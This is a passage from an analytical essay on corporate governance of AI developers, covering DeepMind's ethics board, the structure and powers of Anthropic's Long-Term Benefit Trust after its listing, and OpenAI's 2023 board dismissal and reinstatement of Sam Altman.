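Fried and Reiter are right that the directors' plan failed, and the directors should have seen the danger. They announced a decision that only Unilever could carry out 17 months before it would take effect, which gave Unilever time to find a way around it. But Unilever chose the remedy that made the outcome permanent. If it had respected the directors' claim to control the trademark, Zinger's licence would have expired. The episode is therefore better evidence that a determined owner can defeat a guardian with a contract than that guardians defeat their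 own missions.

The Ben & Jerry's dispute is also an imperfect guide to AI safety. Few people would think the West Bank was obviously a matter for an ice-cream maker's board, but a safety board that objected to a launch after a failed safety test would be doing what its founders had asked, even if the owner still wanted to go ahead.

### DeepMind's ethics board

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. The founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that could match people at most intellectual tasks. Google promised them that an ethics board would oversee the technology and that the company would not use it for military purposes. The journalist Hal Hodson reported in the magazine *1843* in 2019 that a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement gave the board ultimate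 control over any AGI that DeepMind built.

Google never published the board's membership or the contract, so outsiders can't check the terms. As reported, the promise covered only AGI, which left a large gap because a company can sell many powerful models before anybody agrees that one of them qualifies. An owner that wanted to avoid the board would also have an incentive to say that none of its models was AGI yet.

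DeepMind's leaders evidently thought the promise was not enough, because they spent years negotiating for more independence. Parmy Olson reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in May 2021 that they had sought, among other ideas, a legal structure used by nonprofit groups, because they believed a single company should not control such powerful technology. As early as 2017, they had told staff of a plan to separate from Google. Hassabis told staff in April 2021 that Google had ended the talks. A board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

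DeepMind had little bargaining power because it depended on its parent for money. It lost £477 million in 2019, and Alphabet, Google's parent, wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt. An independent DeepMind would have needed someone else to pay for its researchers and computers, or a guarantee that Google would keep paying for work it no longer controlled.

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. Hassabis now runs the combined unit, Google DeepMind, which builds Google's Gemini models. He and his colleagues probably have more influence over releases than DeepMind had in 2014, when it mostly did research. Google DeepMind also has a frontier safety policy and internal councils that review its models. But Hassabis reports to Google's chief executive and the council members are employees, so Google can overrule them if they recommend delaying a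 release.

There is no public report that the 2014 ethics board ever stopped a release. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun delaying some research papers, but to protect Google's competitive position. The promise about military use has weakened. In 2024 about 200 employees signed a letter asking Google to end its contracts with military organisations, and in February 2025 Google removed a commitment not to develop AI for weapons from its published principles. Hassabis co-wrote the post explaining the change. He may have changed his mind, but an outside guardian would not have had to follow him.

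### How to write a stronger promise

An owner's promise can be valuable while keeping it demands little of the owner. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation received more than $68 million over 24 years, and the directors had real influence over ingredients and products. Trouble began when keeping the promise became worse for the owner than breaking it.

Suppose a larger company buys Larkfield, the fictional developer whose model failed its safety test, and promises that an independent safety board may stop any release it reasonably considers unsafe. If the board votes no, the buyer could copy the model's weights to another subsidiary and launch from there, much as Unilever took the Israeli business out of the directors' control. A careful contract would bind the buyer's whole group and require the board's consent before anyone moved the weights. It would also fix the eligibility rules for directors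 on the day of the sale, name someone to choose new directors if they all left, and set aside money for testers and lawyers.

The threat of damages is unlikely to stop the buyer from launching. Delaying the launch would cost $600 million, so if the contract set damages at $100 million per breach, the buyer could launch, pay and still be $500 million better off. The parties could agree on a far higher figure, but American judges refuse to enforce one that they regard as a penalty rather than a reasonable estimate of the loss. With no agreed figure, the board would struggle to prove any loss of its own, because the people harmed by an attack on a water utility would not be parties to the contract.

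Larkfield's board would therefore have three weeks to get an injunction, and the judge would have to accept that the board had the right to sue. The founder could make an injunction more likely by giving the right to sue to a purpose trust outside the group. She could also attach the veto to a golden share held by the trust, so that the buyer could not change the veto alone. Each protection would make Larkfield less attractive to buyers. She would still have to insist on them before signing, since DeepMind's founders were still asking for their own protections seven years after they sold.

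## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to protect the company's mission, a special class of stock in 2023, while they could still set its terms. The stock lets the Trust choose most of the board, which is a stronger footing than the contract that Ben & Jerry's independent directors had to rely on. But since Anthropic's listing in November 2026, one of the Trust's four seats has depended on a committee that the founders are likely to control, and the founders may also be able to override the Trust with their employees' help.

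### The 2023 design

In 2021, Anthropic's agreements with its early investors provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that was due to elect its first director in 2023. According to Anthropic's announcement of the change, the company and its lawyers spent the two years in between looking for weaknesses in the plan, and replaced the committee with the Trust. Morley and colleagues give the most detailed account of the Trust, but they were Anthropic's outside lawyers on the project, so they know the design well and are hardly neutral about it.

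The Trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law, with the same purpose as the company. It has places for five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search. The trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive about new appointments but don't have to follow their advice. Morley and colleagues present the short terms as a way to make trustees re-evaluate one another often. The short terms also mean that if one trustee wants a confrontation with the company, the others can let her term expire within a year instead of dismissing her.

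The Trust's power over the board comes from a class of stock called Class T. This stock at first carried one of five board seats. That number was due to rise to two and then three as time passed or Anthropic reached fundraising targets, and Anthropic promised the Trust a majority within four years. Investors also gained a board seat at the same time. Anthropic reasoned that a company works best with few people to satisfy when it is young, but needs more checks once it is powerful.

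The trustees also receive advance notice of certain acts that could significantly change the company or its business. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous reading of the charter as of September 2026, gives as examples the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares. Notice gives the trustees time to act through the directors they chose, but no power to refuse. Launching a model on Anthropic's own servers might not count as a transfer.

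The trustees' right to information is broader. Under a separate agreement, they can ask for any information reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic may withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' confidential data or to avoid clearly unreasonable expense. Neither exception would normally cover a failed safety test, but the trustees would have to know about the test to ask for its results. They could largely solve this with a standing request for every result that falls short of the frontier safety policy.

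Anthropic wanted the Trust to concentrate on extreme events and did not expect it to take part in daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. The Trust might, for example, make sure that the company's leaders had good reason to check future models for catastrophic risks instead of putting speed to market above everything else. A dispute over whether to launch a model that had failed such a check would clearly fall within that role.

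### Empty seats

Of the five original trustees, only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, is still there.

| Trustee | Background | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | 2023 | Still serving |
| Jason Matheny | Head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute | 2023 | December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher | 2023 | April 2024 |
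| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action, a global health charity | 2023 | January 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Head of Effective Ventures US, a charity | 2023 | January 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank | June 2025 | Still serving |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Former California Supreme Court judge | January 2026 | By October 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the Federal Reserve | July 2026 | Still serving |
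| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard physicist | October 2026 | Still serving |

Matheny left to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left for a job at the US government's AI Safety Institute. After Christiano left, the Trust had only three members for more than a year. Anthropic (2026) announced Cuéllar's appointment on 21 January. According to CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*, the terms of Bahl and Robinson ended at the same time, which brought the Trust back down to three members.

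Cuéllar seems to have stayed for nine months at most. Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust* still listed him as a trustee in July. Stubbs filled one of two vacancies when he joined on 21 October, a date that CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* confirms. UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*, which relays a Fortune report, names only Shah, Fontaine and Bernanke as his fellow trustees. The Trust therefore approached the listing with four trustees, and appears not to have had all five since 2023. If the trustees decide by majority, as trustees usually do, a two-two split would prevent a decision.

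An empty seat on the company's board did more harm. The Trust had appointed Jay Kreps, who runs the software company Confluent, as a director in 2024. He resigned in May 2026, and loops found that the Trust had still not replaced him as of 7 October. By then the board had grown to seven seats. The Trust could fill four but had filled only three, with Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela, the president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom the holders of preferred stock had elected. This left the board with six directors, and the charter let the chief executive break a tie.

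For more than four months, the Trust was entitled to choose a majority of the board but had not done so. During that time, Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public and redesigned its voting rights. The delay may have had a good reason, such as a difficult search or a wish to settle the new structure first. But the Trust left its main power, choosing directors, partly unused while the company was deciding who would control it after the listing.

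### The five share classes

Anthropic submitted a draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission confidentially in June 2026. It made the prospectus public on 26 October, and its shares began trading on 19 November. The listed company has five classes of common stock, which NDTV Profit describes:

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | Yes | One per share |
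| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | On limited matters only |
| F | Founder LLC, a company made up of the seven co-founders | None | 50.1% on general shareholder matters, including elections of directors outside Class T |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Yes | None, except where the law requires one |
| T | The Trust | None | Elects and removes the Class T directors |

The weight of the Class F share adjusts automatically, so new Class A shares do not dilute it, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Each co-founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, so any four of the seven can direct the share, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Dario Amodei therefore cannot control the vote alone. If the co-founders can't reach a majority, the LLC generally votes in proportion to the Class A shareholders. The co-founders can also vote their own Class A shares as they like.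 Together they had about 1.7 billion Class A shares at the end of September, including some options, judging from the holdings listed by Financial Express.

The founders' control has no expiry date, but it ends if too few of them remain. If there are fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row, the company takes back the Class F share without payment 450 days later. The founders' majority would last about a year and a half after their number fell below three. The Trust would then keep its seats, and Class A shareholders would elect the other directors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the Trust will run Anthropic once enough founders leave.

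The Trust may not be able to replace directors quickly. The Standard reported that once Class F ends, the board will divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. Under Delaware law, shareholders can normally remove a director on a staggered board mid-term only for cause, such as misconduct. Unless the charter makes an exception for Class T directors, the trustees might have to wait up to three years to replace one who kept siding with the chief executive.

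Anthropic is also a "controlled company", Nasdaq's term for one in which a single holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. Such a company does not need an independent committee to nominate directors, and Anthropic has put Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, on its nominating committee. The Standard attributes the exemption to the Trust's power over the board, while The Legal 500 attributes it to the Class F share, which Anthropic arranged to issue just before the offering. If The Standard is right, the Trust's power helped Amodei join a committee that can reject one of the Trust's nominees.

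The board also has a safety and risk committee. The Trust chose both of its members, Narasimhan and Liddell. Serving on the committee gives them a standing reason to ask for test results. OpenAI's safety committee can stop a launch, but nothing in The Standard's report suggests that Anthropic's can.

Investors can still put pressure on the company by selling. According to *Anthropic Aktie*, an analysis on a German investor site, strategic partners including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft were due to buy $26 billion of shares at the offer price, with no minimum holding period. That is slightly under 2% of the company at the analysis's highest valuation, $1.4 trillion. The partners could sell at once if a delay displeased them, but they could not vote the directors out.

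### Counting the votes on a contested release

According to Head Topics, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust directly elects three of the company's seven directors. Other shareholders, in practice the founders, elect another three. The Trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the nominating committee's consent.

If the founders' three directors all support the launch, the result depends on the other four seats:

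| Seventh director | If all three of the Trust's other directors want a delay | If one of those three prefers to launch |
|---|---|---|
| Wants a delay | Delay, 4–3 | Launch, 4–3, unless the Trust replaces the defector in time |
| Wants to launch | Launch, 4–3 | Launch, 5–2 |
| Seat is empty | Tie, 3–3 | Launch, 4–2 |

Class T directors make up a majority of the board, as accounts of the prospectus say, but that majority depends on the seventh director, whom the founders' side had to accept and the Trust cannot dismiss by itself. The Trust can replace any of its other three directors who opposes a delay, which is enough to get one if the seventh director agrees. If the seventh director wants to launch, the Trust could still lose the vote even after replacing all three.

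A tie would also let the launch go ahead. The executives already have authority to release the model, so a proposal to stop them fails at 3–3, whether or not the chief executive kept his casting vote after the listing. A tie would block the launch only if Anthropic's rules required the board to approve each major release in advance and gave nobody a casting vote.

An empty seventh seat therefore favors whoever wants to launch. The nominating committee could reject one candidate after another with little harm to the founders, while the trustees would lack a majority until the seat was filled. That gives the trustees a strong reason to propose someone the founders already like. Such a person may be excellent, and may well vote for a delay if the test results are bad enough. But the Trust has to compromise when it fills the seat, long before anyone knows which model will be in dispute.

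The count may be unfair to the founders, who left OpenAI to build AI more cautiously and might want the delay themselves. If four of them did, they could direct the Class F share and choose cautious directors without the Trust's help. The Trust's votes matter mainly when most of the founders want to launch. The Trust's directors might also have good reasons to disagree with the trustees, and nobody can lawfully order them to vote a particular way.

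Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor, thinks the Trust can hold Anthropic to account on matters such as AI safety only up to a point. On this count, the Trust reaches that point when the founders and the seventh director agree.

### Replacing a director, then the chief executive

Suppose the seventh director wants a delay but one of the Trust's other three does not, and the trustees have three weeks to act. If they have a standing right to see test results and a candidate who has already agreed to serve, they might need two days to decide and a third to replace the director who opposes the delay. The Trust is the sole owner of its share, so it probably doesn't have to call a shareholders' meeting. The new director might need three more days to read the report and meet with the board. The whole process would then take about six days, leaving about two weeks.

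Without a candidate ready, the Trust would probably fail to appoint a director in time to stop a launch. It left Kreps's seat empty for more than four months. It could act faster in an emergency, but two weeks may be too short to find a qualified person who has no conflicts of interest and is willing to join a board in order to stop a launch. The Trust could keep a list of two or three reserve candidates with almost no effort.

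If the board orders a delay and the chief executive refuses to carry it out, the directors would have to dismiss him. An Anthropic spokesperson said in 2023 that the Trust "could not remove the CEO or President", according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. That was accurate, but the directors whom the trustees choose can dismiss the chief executive if they have a majority. They would again need the seventh director, because Amodei could normally vote on his own job and a 3–3 vote would leave him in charge. If he did not vote, the Trust's three directors could dismiss him 3–2 even with the seventh seat empty.

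Even if the chief executive were dismissed, he would still be a director and a member of Founder LLC, and the Trust has no power to remove him from either position. Any four founders could keep re-electing him to the board. An interim chief executive would have to carry out the delay while the former one sat on the board and, quite possibly, while his closest colleagues still ran the teams that built the model.

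Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, spent the weekend of Altman's dismissal from OpenAI telling worried investors and customers that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic (Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*). Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, told TheWrap that it could happen there. Hadfield was right about the law, because a majority of directors can dismiss a chief executive. The founders' say over the seventh seat has since made such a dismissal less likely.

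Press accounts differ on whether the Trust has a faster way to block decisions than choosing directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes the Trust as able to block important decisions. NDTV Profit and Libnanews describe only the power to choose directors and an advisory role. The *Journal* may have meant that the Trust can block decisions through the board, or it may know of terms that Anthropic has not published. If the Trust does have a direct veto, the trustees could stop a launch in a day without the seventh director, which would change the count above.

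### Who can override the Trust

In 2023 Morley and colleagues described three ways to change the Trust's powers. The trustees could agree on a change with the shareholders. They could also agree on one with the directors, but only until the trustees gained the right to elect a majority of the board. Finally, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise as the Trust gained power, but Anthropic's announcement did not give the figures.

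The missing figures prompted the best-known criticism of the Trust. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust Is Powerless*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked AI developers' safety practices on his site AI Lab Watch, argued that shareholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the Trust. He wrote that Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do anything its shareholders disliked. Without accusing anyone of sabotage, he argued that well-meaning lawyers could easily produce a document that left the Trust helpless, because it is hard to set up a trust that can act against people with huge sums at stake.

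He then obtained the charter from Delaware. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reports that changing the Trust's rights in the charter required a shareholder vote above a set threshold and approval by at least three-quarters of the board. On a five-member board, that meant four directors, so once the Trust had elected three, any change would need the support of at least two of them. He had feared worse and called this a small positive update, but he still had not seen the Trust Agreement, which governs the trustees.

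By late 2025, shareholders could override the Trust with either 85% of the voting stock or a combination of three-quarters of the founders' shares, half of the earliest preferred stock and three-quarters of the other voting preferred stock. Both routes were difficult because anyone with more than 15% of the votes could have blocked the first, and the founders could have blocked the second.

The charter that loops read a year later contained no clause allowing other shareholders to override the Trust. Converting the Class T stock into ordinary shares required the Trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several other classes. But Morley and colleagues had explained that the charter, the Trust Agreement and the related contracts all used the same amendment process, so shareholders might still have been able to override the Trust by rewriting the Trust Agreement, for example to let someone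 else choose the trustees. The Class T stock would then keep all its rights, but different people would control them. Loops presumed that the Trust Agreement contained some such mechanism.

Loops also expected Anthropic to amend the charter again before it listed. After reading the prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The two accounts are compatible because they describe different stages of the company's structure. Other reports fit Mowshowitz's conclusion. In September, stol.it's *Anthropic plant vor Börsengang Gründerstimmenmehrheit* reported that Anthropic planned to give employees a special class of stock with the deciding vote on certain questions. NDTV Profit describes Class E as having votes on limited matters and no other rights, and Anthropic would have little reason to create such a class unless those matters were important.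 The Standard reports that the prospectus provides for a time when the Class T stock no longer exists, in order to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

Founders and employees acting together can most likely change or end the Trust's rights. It is unclear what majority of employees this requires, whether Class A shareholders must also agree, and whether the Trust Agreement still contains a separate way to do this.

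If Mowshowitz is right, outside investors have lost much of their influence over the override to insiders. That protects the Trust from a fund that wants faster growth, but it offers much less protection in a dispute over a release, where the trustees' opponents would be the founders. Employees might act as a check on the founders, but their stock gives many of them a reason to favour a launch, and most of OpenAI's staff sided with Altman when the directors dismissed him in 2023.

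### The designers' reply

The designers of the Trust defend the override as a failsafe, because the trustees choose their own successors and answer to no electorate. If the trustees became incompetent, or fell under the influence of a government or a faction, no ordinary vote could remove them. Morley and colleagues also note that the override protects shareholders, who have risked their money on an untested structure. In 2023, Anthropic called the Trust an experiment, said it was not yet ready to recommend it to others, and noted that people rarely get something like this right on the first try.

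This is a good argument for having some override. A perpetual body that nobody can correct would be dangerous in a company that may become very powerful, and a rising threshold is a sensible way to learn from early mistakes. The argument is weaker for an override that people can use during a dispute. Suppose the board orders a four-month delay, and the founders and employees take two months to strip the Trust of its seats and elect new directors. The model would come out two months before the delay was due to end, without the repair. The trustees would know this from the start, so they might settle for a shorter delay or not ask for one.

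If an override took effect only after a waiting period of a year, the founders and employees could still use it to remove bad trustees, but not to rescue a particular launch. The trustees would also have time to make their case in public. The drawback is that dangerous trustees would stay for a year too, which is a long time in AI. A shorter wait in cases of proven misconduct would partly solve this problem.

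### What outsiders can read

Outsiders can read much more about Anthropic's governance than they could in 2023. Stein-Perlman published the charters Anthropic had filed up to 2024, as Willison found, and the September 2026 charter is also public. The prospectus describes the share classes and Founder LLC's voting rules in detail, and Anthropic has also published its earlier drafts.

As of 7 October 2026, Anthropic had published neither the Trust Agreement nor a Voting Agreement that the Trust appears to have signed. Loops suspects the Voting Agreement could oblige the Trust to appoint certain directors. Two weeks later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the Trust's terms were still undisclosed. Loops thought both documents might come out with the listing, and companies often attach such agreements to their filings. But the press accounts of the 26 October filing do not quote either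 one, so it is unclear whether investors can now check who may enforce the Trust, amend it or limit its choices.

The Voting Agreement could matter as much as the override. If it required the trustees to choose directors from a list the founders had approved, all four of the Trust's seats would resemble the seventh seat. There is no evidence of such a term, and Anthropic could show whether it exists by publishing the agreement.

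### Whether the trustees would want to intervene

Mowshowitz also criticizes the Trust's membership, which he thinks still makes it look like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The table of trustees supports him. In 2023 they included Christiano, one of the best-known researchers on AI safety. The four serving when Stubbs joined come from global health, national security, economics and physics. Stubbs has written about how hard it is to reproduce research done with AI, which is useful but fairly different from judging whether a model could help someone attack a water utility.

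The directors the Trust has chosen have mostly run large organisations. Narasimhan's experience is probably the most relevant, because a drug company has to hold back a promising product until its trials are finished, even when each month of waiting is expensive. He and his colleagues may have the judgment a contested release requires, but they will depend on Anthropic's own staff to explain the test results.

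Bebchuk and Tallarita's objection to stakeholder governance applies to the trustees in a milder form. The trustees have no financial reason to favour or oppose a launch, and a public fight with the founders of one of the world's most valuable companies would be unpleasant. To oppose a launch, they would have to care enough about the risk to start that fight and know enough to be confident they were right. The fifth trustee's seat was still empty after Stubbs joined, and the trustees could fill it so that the Trust again has a member who can interpret safety tests without the company's help.

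## OpenAI's nonprofit board and the dismissal it could not sustain

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit directors used their clear legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later they agreed to take him back, and three of the four who had voted to remove him left the board. There is no public sign that Anthropic's trustees have ever confronted that company's founders.

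### A company with a cap on profits

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2019 its leaders thought they needed billions of dollars for computers and staff, far more than donors would give, so they created a for-profit company underneath the nonprofit. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could receive up to a fixed multiple of what they put in, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit.

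OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. As TechCrunch pointed out at the time, someone who invested $10 million would reach the cap only after making $1 billion. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds. Until their returns approached the cap, investors had the same reasons to want growth as any other shareholder.

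The nonprofit kept control by owning the general partner, the company with authority to manage the business. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) traces this chain down to a further subsidiary in which Microsoft held 49%. The subsidiary's investors signed an agreement with a warning that it might never make a profit and that they would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

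The directors owed their duties to the nonprofit's charitable purpose, and investors had no vote in choosing them. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the company, and those who did could not vote on matters where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. On paper, the directors were in a stronger position than Anthropic's trustees are now, because they could protect the mission directly rather than through others, and no founder held shares that could outvote them. The arrangement lasted until October 2025, when OpenAI replaced the capped-profit company with a public benefit corporation.

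### Five days in November

In November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University.

Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a partial record of his sworn testimony in October 2025 for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". After a series of departures, Sutskever and the three independent directors formed that majority with four of the six votes, and would lose it if any one of them dissented.

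On Friday 17 November, the board announced that Altman was leaving because he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, which hindered their work. It named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive (OpenAI, 2023). Brockman lost his position as chair and was supposed to stay on as an employee, but he quit the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed a report that three more people had left, including the director of research.

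**Saturday 18 November.** Sutskever testified that, on this day or the next, the directors held a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He did not know which side had proposed it. He opposed the idea, the other directors were "a lot more supportive", and the talks ended quickly over practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. At some point after the dismissal, OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that destruction would be consistent with the mission.

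On Sunday 19 November, talks on bringing Altman back failed, and Sutskever told staff that Altman would not return, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement*. The directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that Altman would join Microsoft.

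On Monday 20 November, employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* quoted their demand that every director resign and their statement that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for the whole staff. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The newspaper's sources also said that some investors were considering legal action. Murati signed the letter, and so did Sutskever, who had helped to organise the dismissal three days earlier.

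On Tuesday 21 November, the remaining three directors agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman, though they had seemed ready to test whether the staff would really leave. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, as chair and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. In the messages OpenAI published about the return, Taylor promised an independent review and said Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board.

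Under these terms, the board gave in on most points but not all. The staff had wanted every director to leave, but D'Angelo kept his seat. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back without their board seats, although Altman regained his the following March.

### What the directors had not been told

The board's complaint about candour covered at least one major release. Toner said in a 2024 interview that Altman had withheld information for years and had sometimes lied outright. Her example was the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, of which she said, "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Fortune, 2024). She also said he had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so the directors could not tell how well those processes worked.

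Shivon Zilis, who was a director when ChatGPT came out, gave similar evidence at the Musk trial in May 2026. She said the entire board had voiced "extreme concern" that such a big event had happened without any communication, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026). Zilis is close to Musk, and his lawyers represented her, but Toner, who has no such tie, supports her on this point. The omission may have been less deliberate than it sounds, because OpenAI introduced ChatGPT as a research preview and its executives may not have foreseen how many people would use it. Even so, the directors could not have objected to the launch beforehand, whatever powers they held, because they had not been told about it.

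A dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, comes closer to a contested release decision. OpenAI had an internal Deployment Safety Board that reviewed models before launch. According to Futurism, Murati testified that Altman falsely told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip that review. Sutskever included the incident in the memo he wrote for the independent directors. But when OpenAI's lawyer questioned him, he admitted he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review or whether Altman had opposed one.

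Musk's lawyers argued that Altman had released the model without a safety review. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and their hired expert, said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Schizer based his opinion on facts the lawyers had asked him to assume. Murati's testimony is good evidence that somebody gave her false information about a safety check, but it does not establish that OpenAI skipped the check.

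### Whether safety was the reason

News reports during the first weekend suggested that the board had acted because Altman was underestimating the dangers of the technology. Gulf News reported that Shear denied this when he took the job. Later that month, Toner wrote that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company, not a desire to slow its work.

The law firm WilmerHale reached the same conclusion after interviewing dozens of people and reviewing more than 30,000 documents. In the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the board's public statement had accurately described its reasons. It also found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did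 not mandate removal".

The review warrants caution because it reported to Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back, and because OpenAI released only a summary. Zilis told the jury her biggest concern was that, in her view, the firm had not told the public what had really happened. But Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt that Taylor and Summers were independent.

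Testimony at the trial mostly added detail. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that Toner described a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and resistance to oversight, with no single cause. Sutskever confirmed that his 52-page memo accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. McCauley said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Altman rejected this description under oath, so whether he lied, and how often, remains in dispute, although several people who worked closely with him say he did.

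Safety seems to have played a part in Altman's dismissal, although no director has said that the board acted to stop a particular model. McCauley connected her worries about oversight to a time when the stakes for AI safety were about to become much higher. According to 97.9 WEVE, Sutskever told the court that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI. The directors most likely acted because they did not trust what Altman told them, which mattered so much to them partly because they relied on him for information about safety. This explanation fits both WilmerHale's findings and the directors' own accounts.

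### Why a complete legal power failed

The directors kept their legal majority even after Sutskever changed sides, because Friday's vote had left a board of four and the other three could still outvote him. Staff and investors had no right to remove directors. If the three had kept to their decision, Shear would have remained chief executive.

But if all 747 signatories had left, he would have had only 23 employees. The nonprofit would still have controlled the existing models and the brand, but it could not have built the next model without researchers or the computing capacity that Microsoft supplied. Altman's team would have had both at Microsoft. Zilis recalled Nadella saying that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them", which she found terrifying.

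Microsoft's offer also made the letter easy to sign. Resigning alone is risky, but these employees were only threatening to leave, and Microsoft had promised jobs for all of them. They also had money at stake, because OpenAI had been arranging a sale of existing shares, including employees' shares, at a valuation of $80 billion to $90 billion. Aprill and colleagues suggest that the protest would have meant more from people with no interest in selling shares. For example, an employee who expected to sell $1 million of shares might get nothing for them if the company fell apart, and a job at Microsoft would not necessarily replace the money. She would do best if the board gave way, and signing the letter made that more likely at almost no risk to her.

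Money may not have been the main motive. Many employees may have admired Altman, or been angry that nobody would tell them what he had done. Because the directors gave in, nobody learned how many employees would have left. The directors might have won better terms by waiting a few more days, but they would have risked losing much of the company.

The directors had also prepared very little. Murati, their interim chief executive, wanted Altman back within days, even though most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo had come from her. She testified that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", and that the board had not followed a process people could trust or been open about its reasons. WilmerHale found that the directors had given important stakeholders no advance notice and had not expected the dismissal to destabilise the company. Sutskever had not thought that employees would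 "feel strongly either way".

Secrecy explains some of this. Sutskever sent his memo by disappearing email, and only to the independent directors, because he believed that if Altman learned of the discussions he would "find a way to make them disappear". He may have been right, since a chief executive with three weeks' warning could have rallied the staff before the vote instead of after it. Microsoft, which had invested $10 billion that year, might well have warned him. Any guardian planning to dismiss a popular chief executive faces the same problem, because the people whose support it most needs are also the most likely to warn him.

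From Friday afternoon the directors had nothing left to hide from Altman, so secrecy does not explain why they gave the public no examples of what he had done. They may have been following legal advice or protecting Murati, whose screenshots would have been easy to trace. Toner described the ChatGPT launch in public six months later, when Altman was already back on the board.

### The case that the board misused a sound power

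Another reading is that the dismissal failed because of the directors' mistakes rather than the limits of their power. On this view, a nonprofit board should be able to dismiss its chief executive, but this one did it badly. WilmerHale found that the directors rushed, made no full inquiry and gave Altman no chance to answer their concerns. Sutskever agreed that the process was rushed and attributed this to the board's inexperience.

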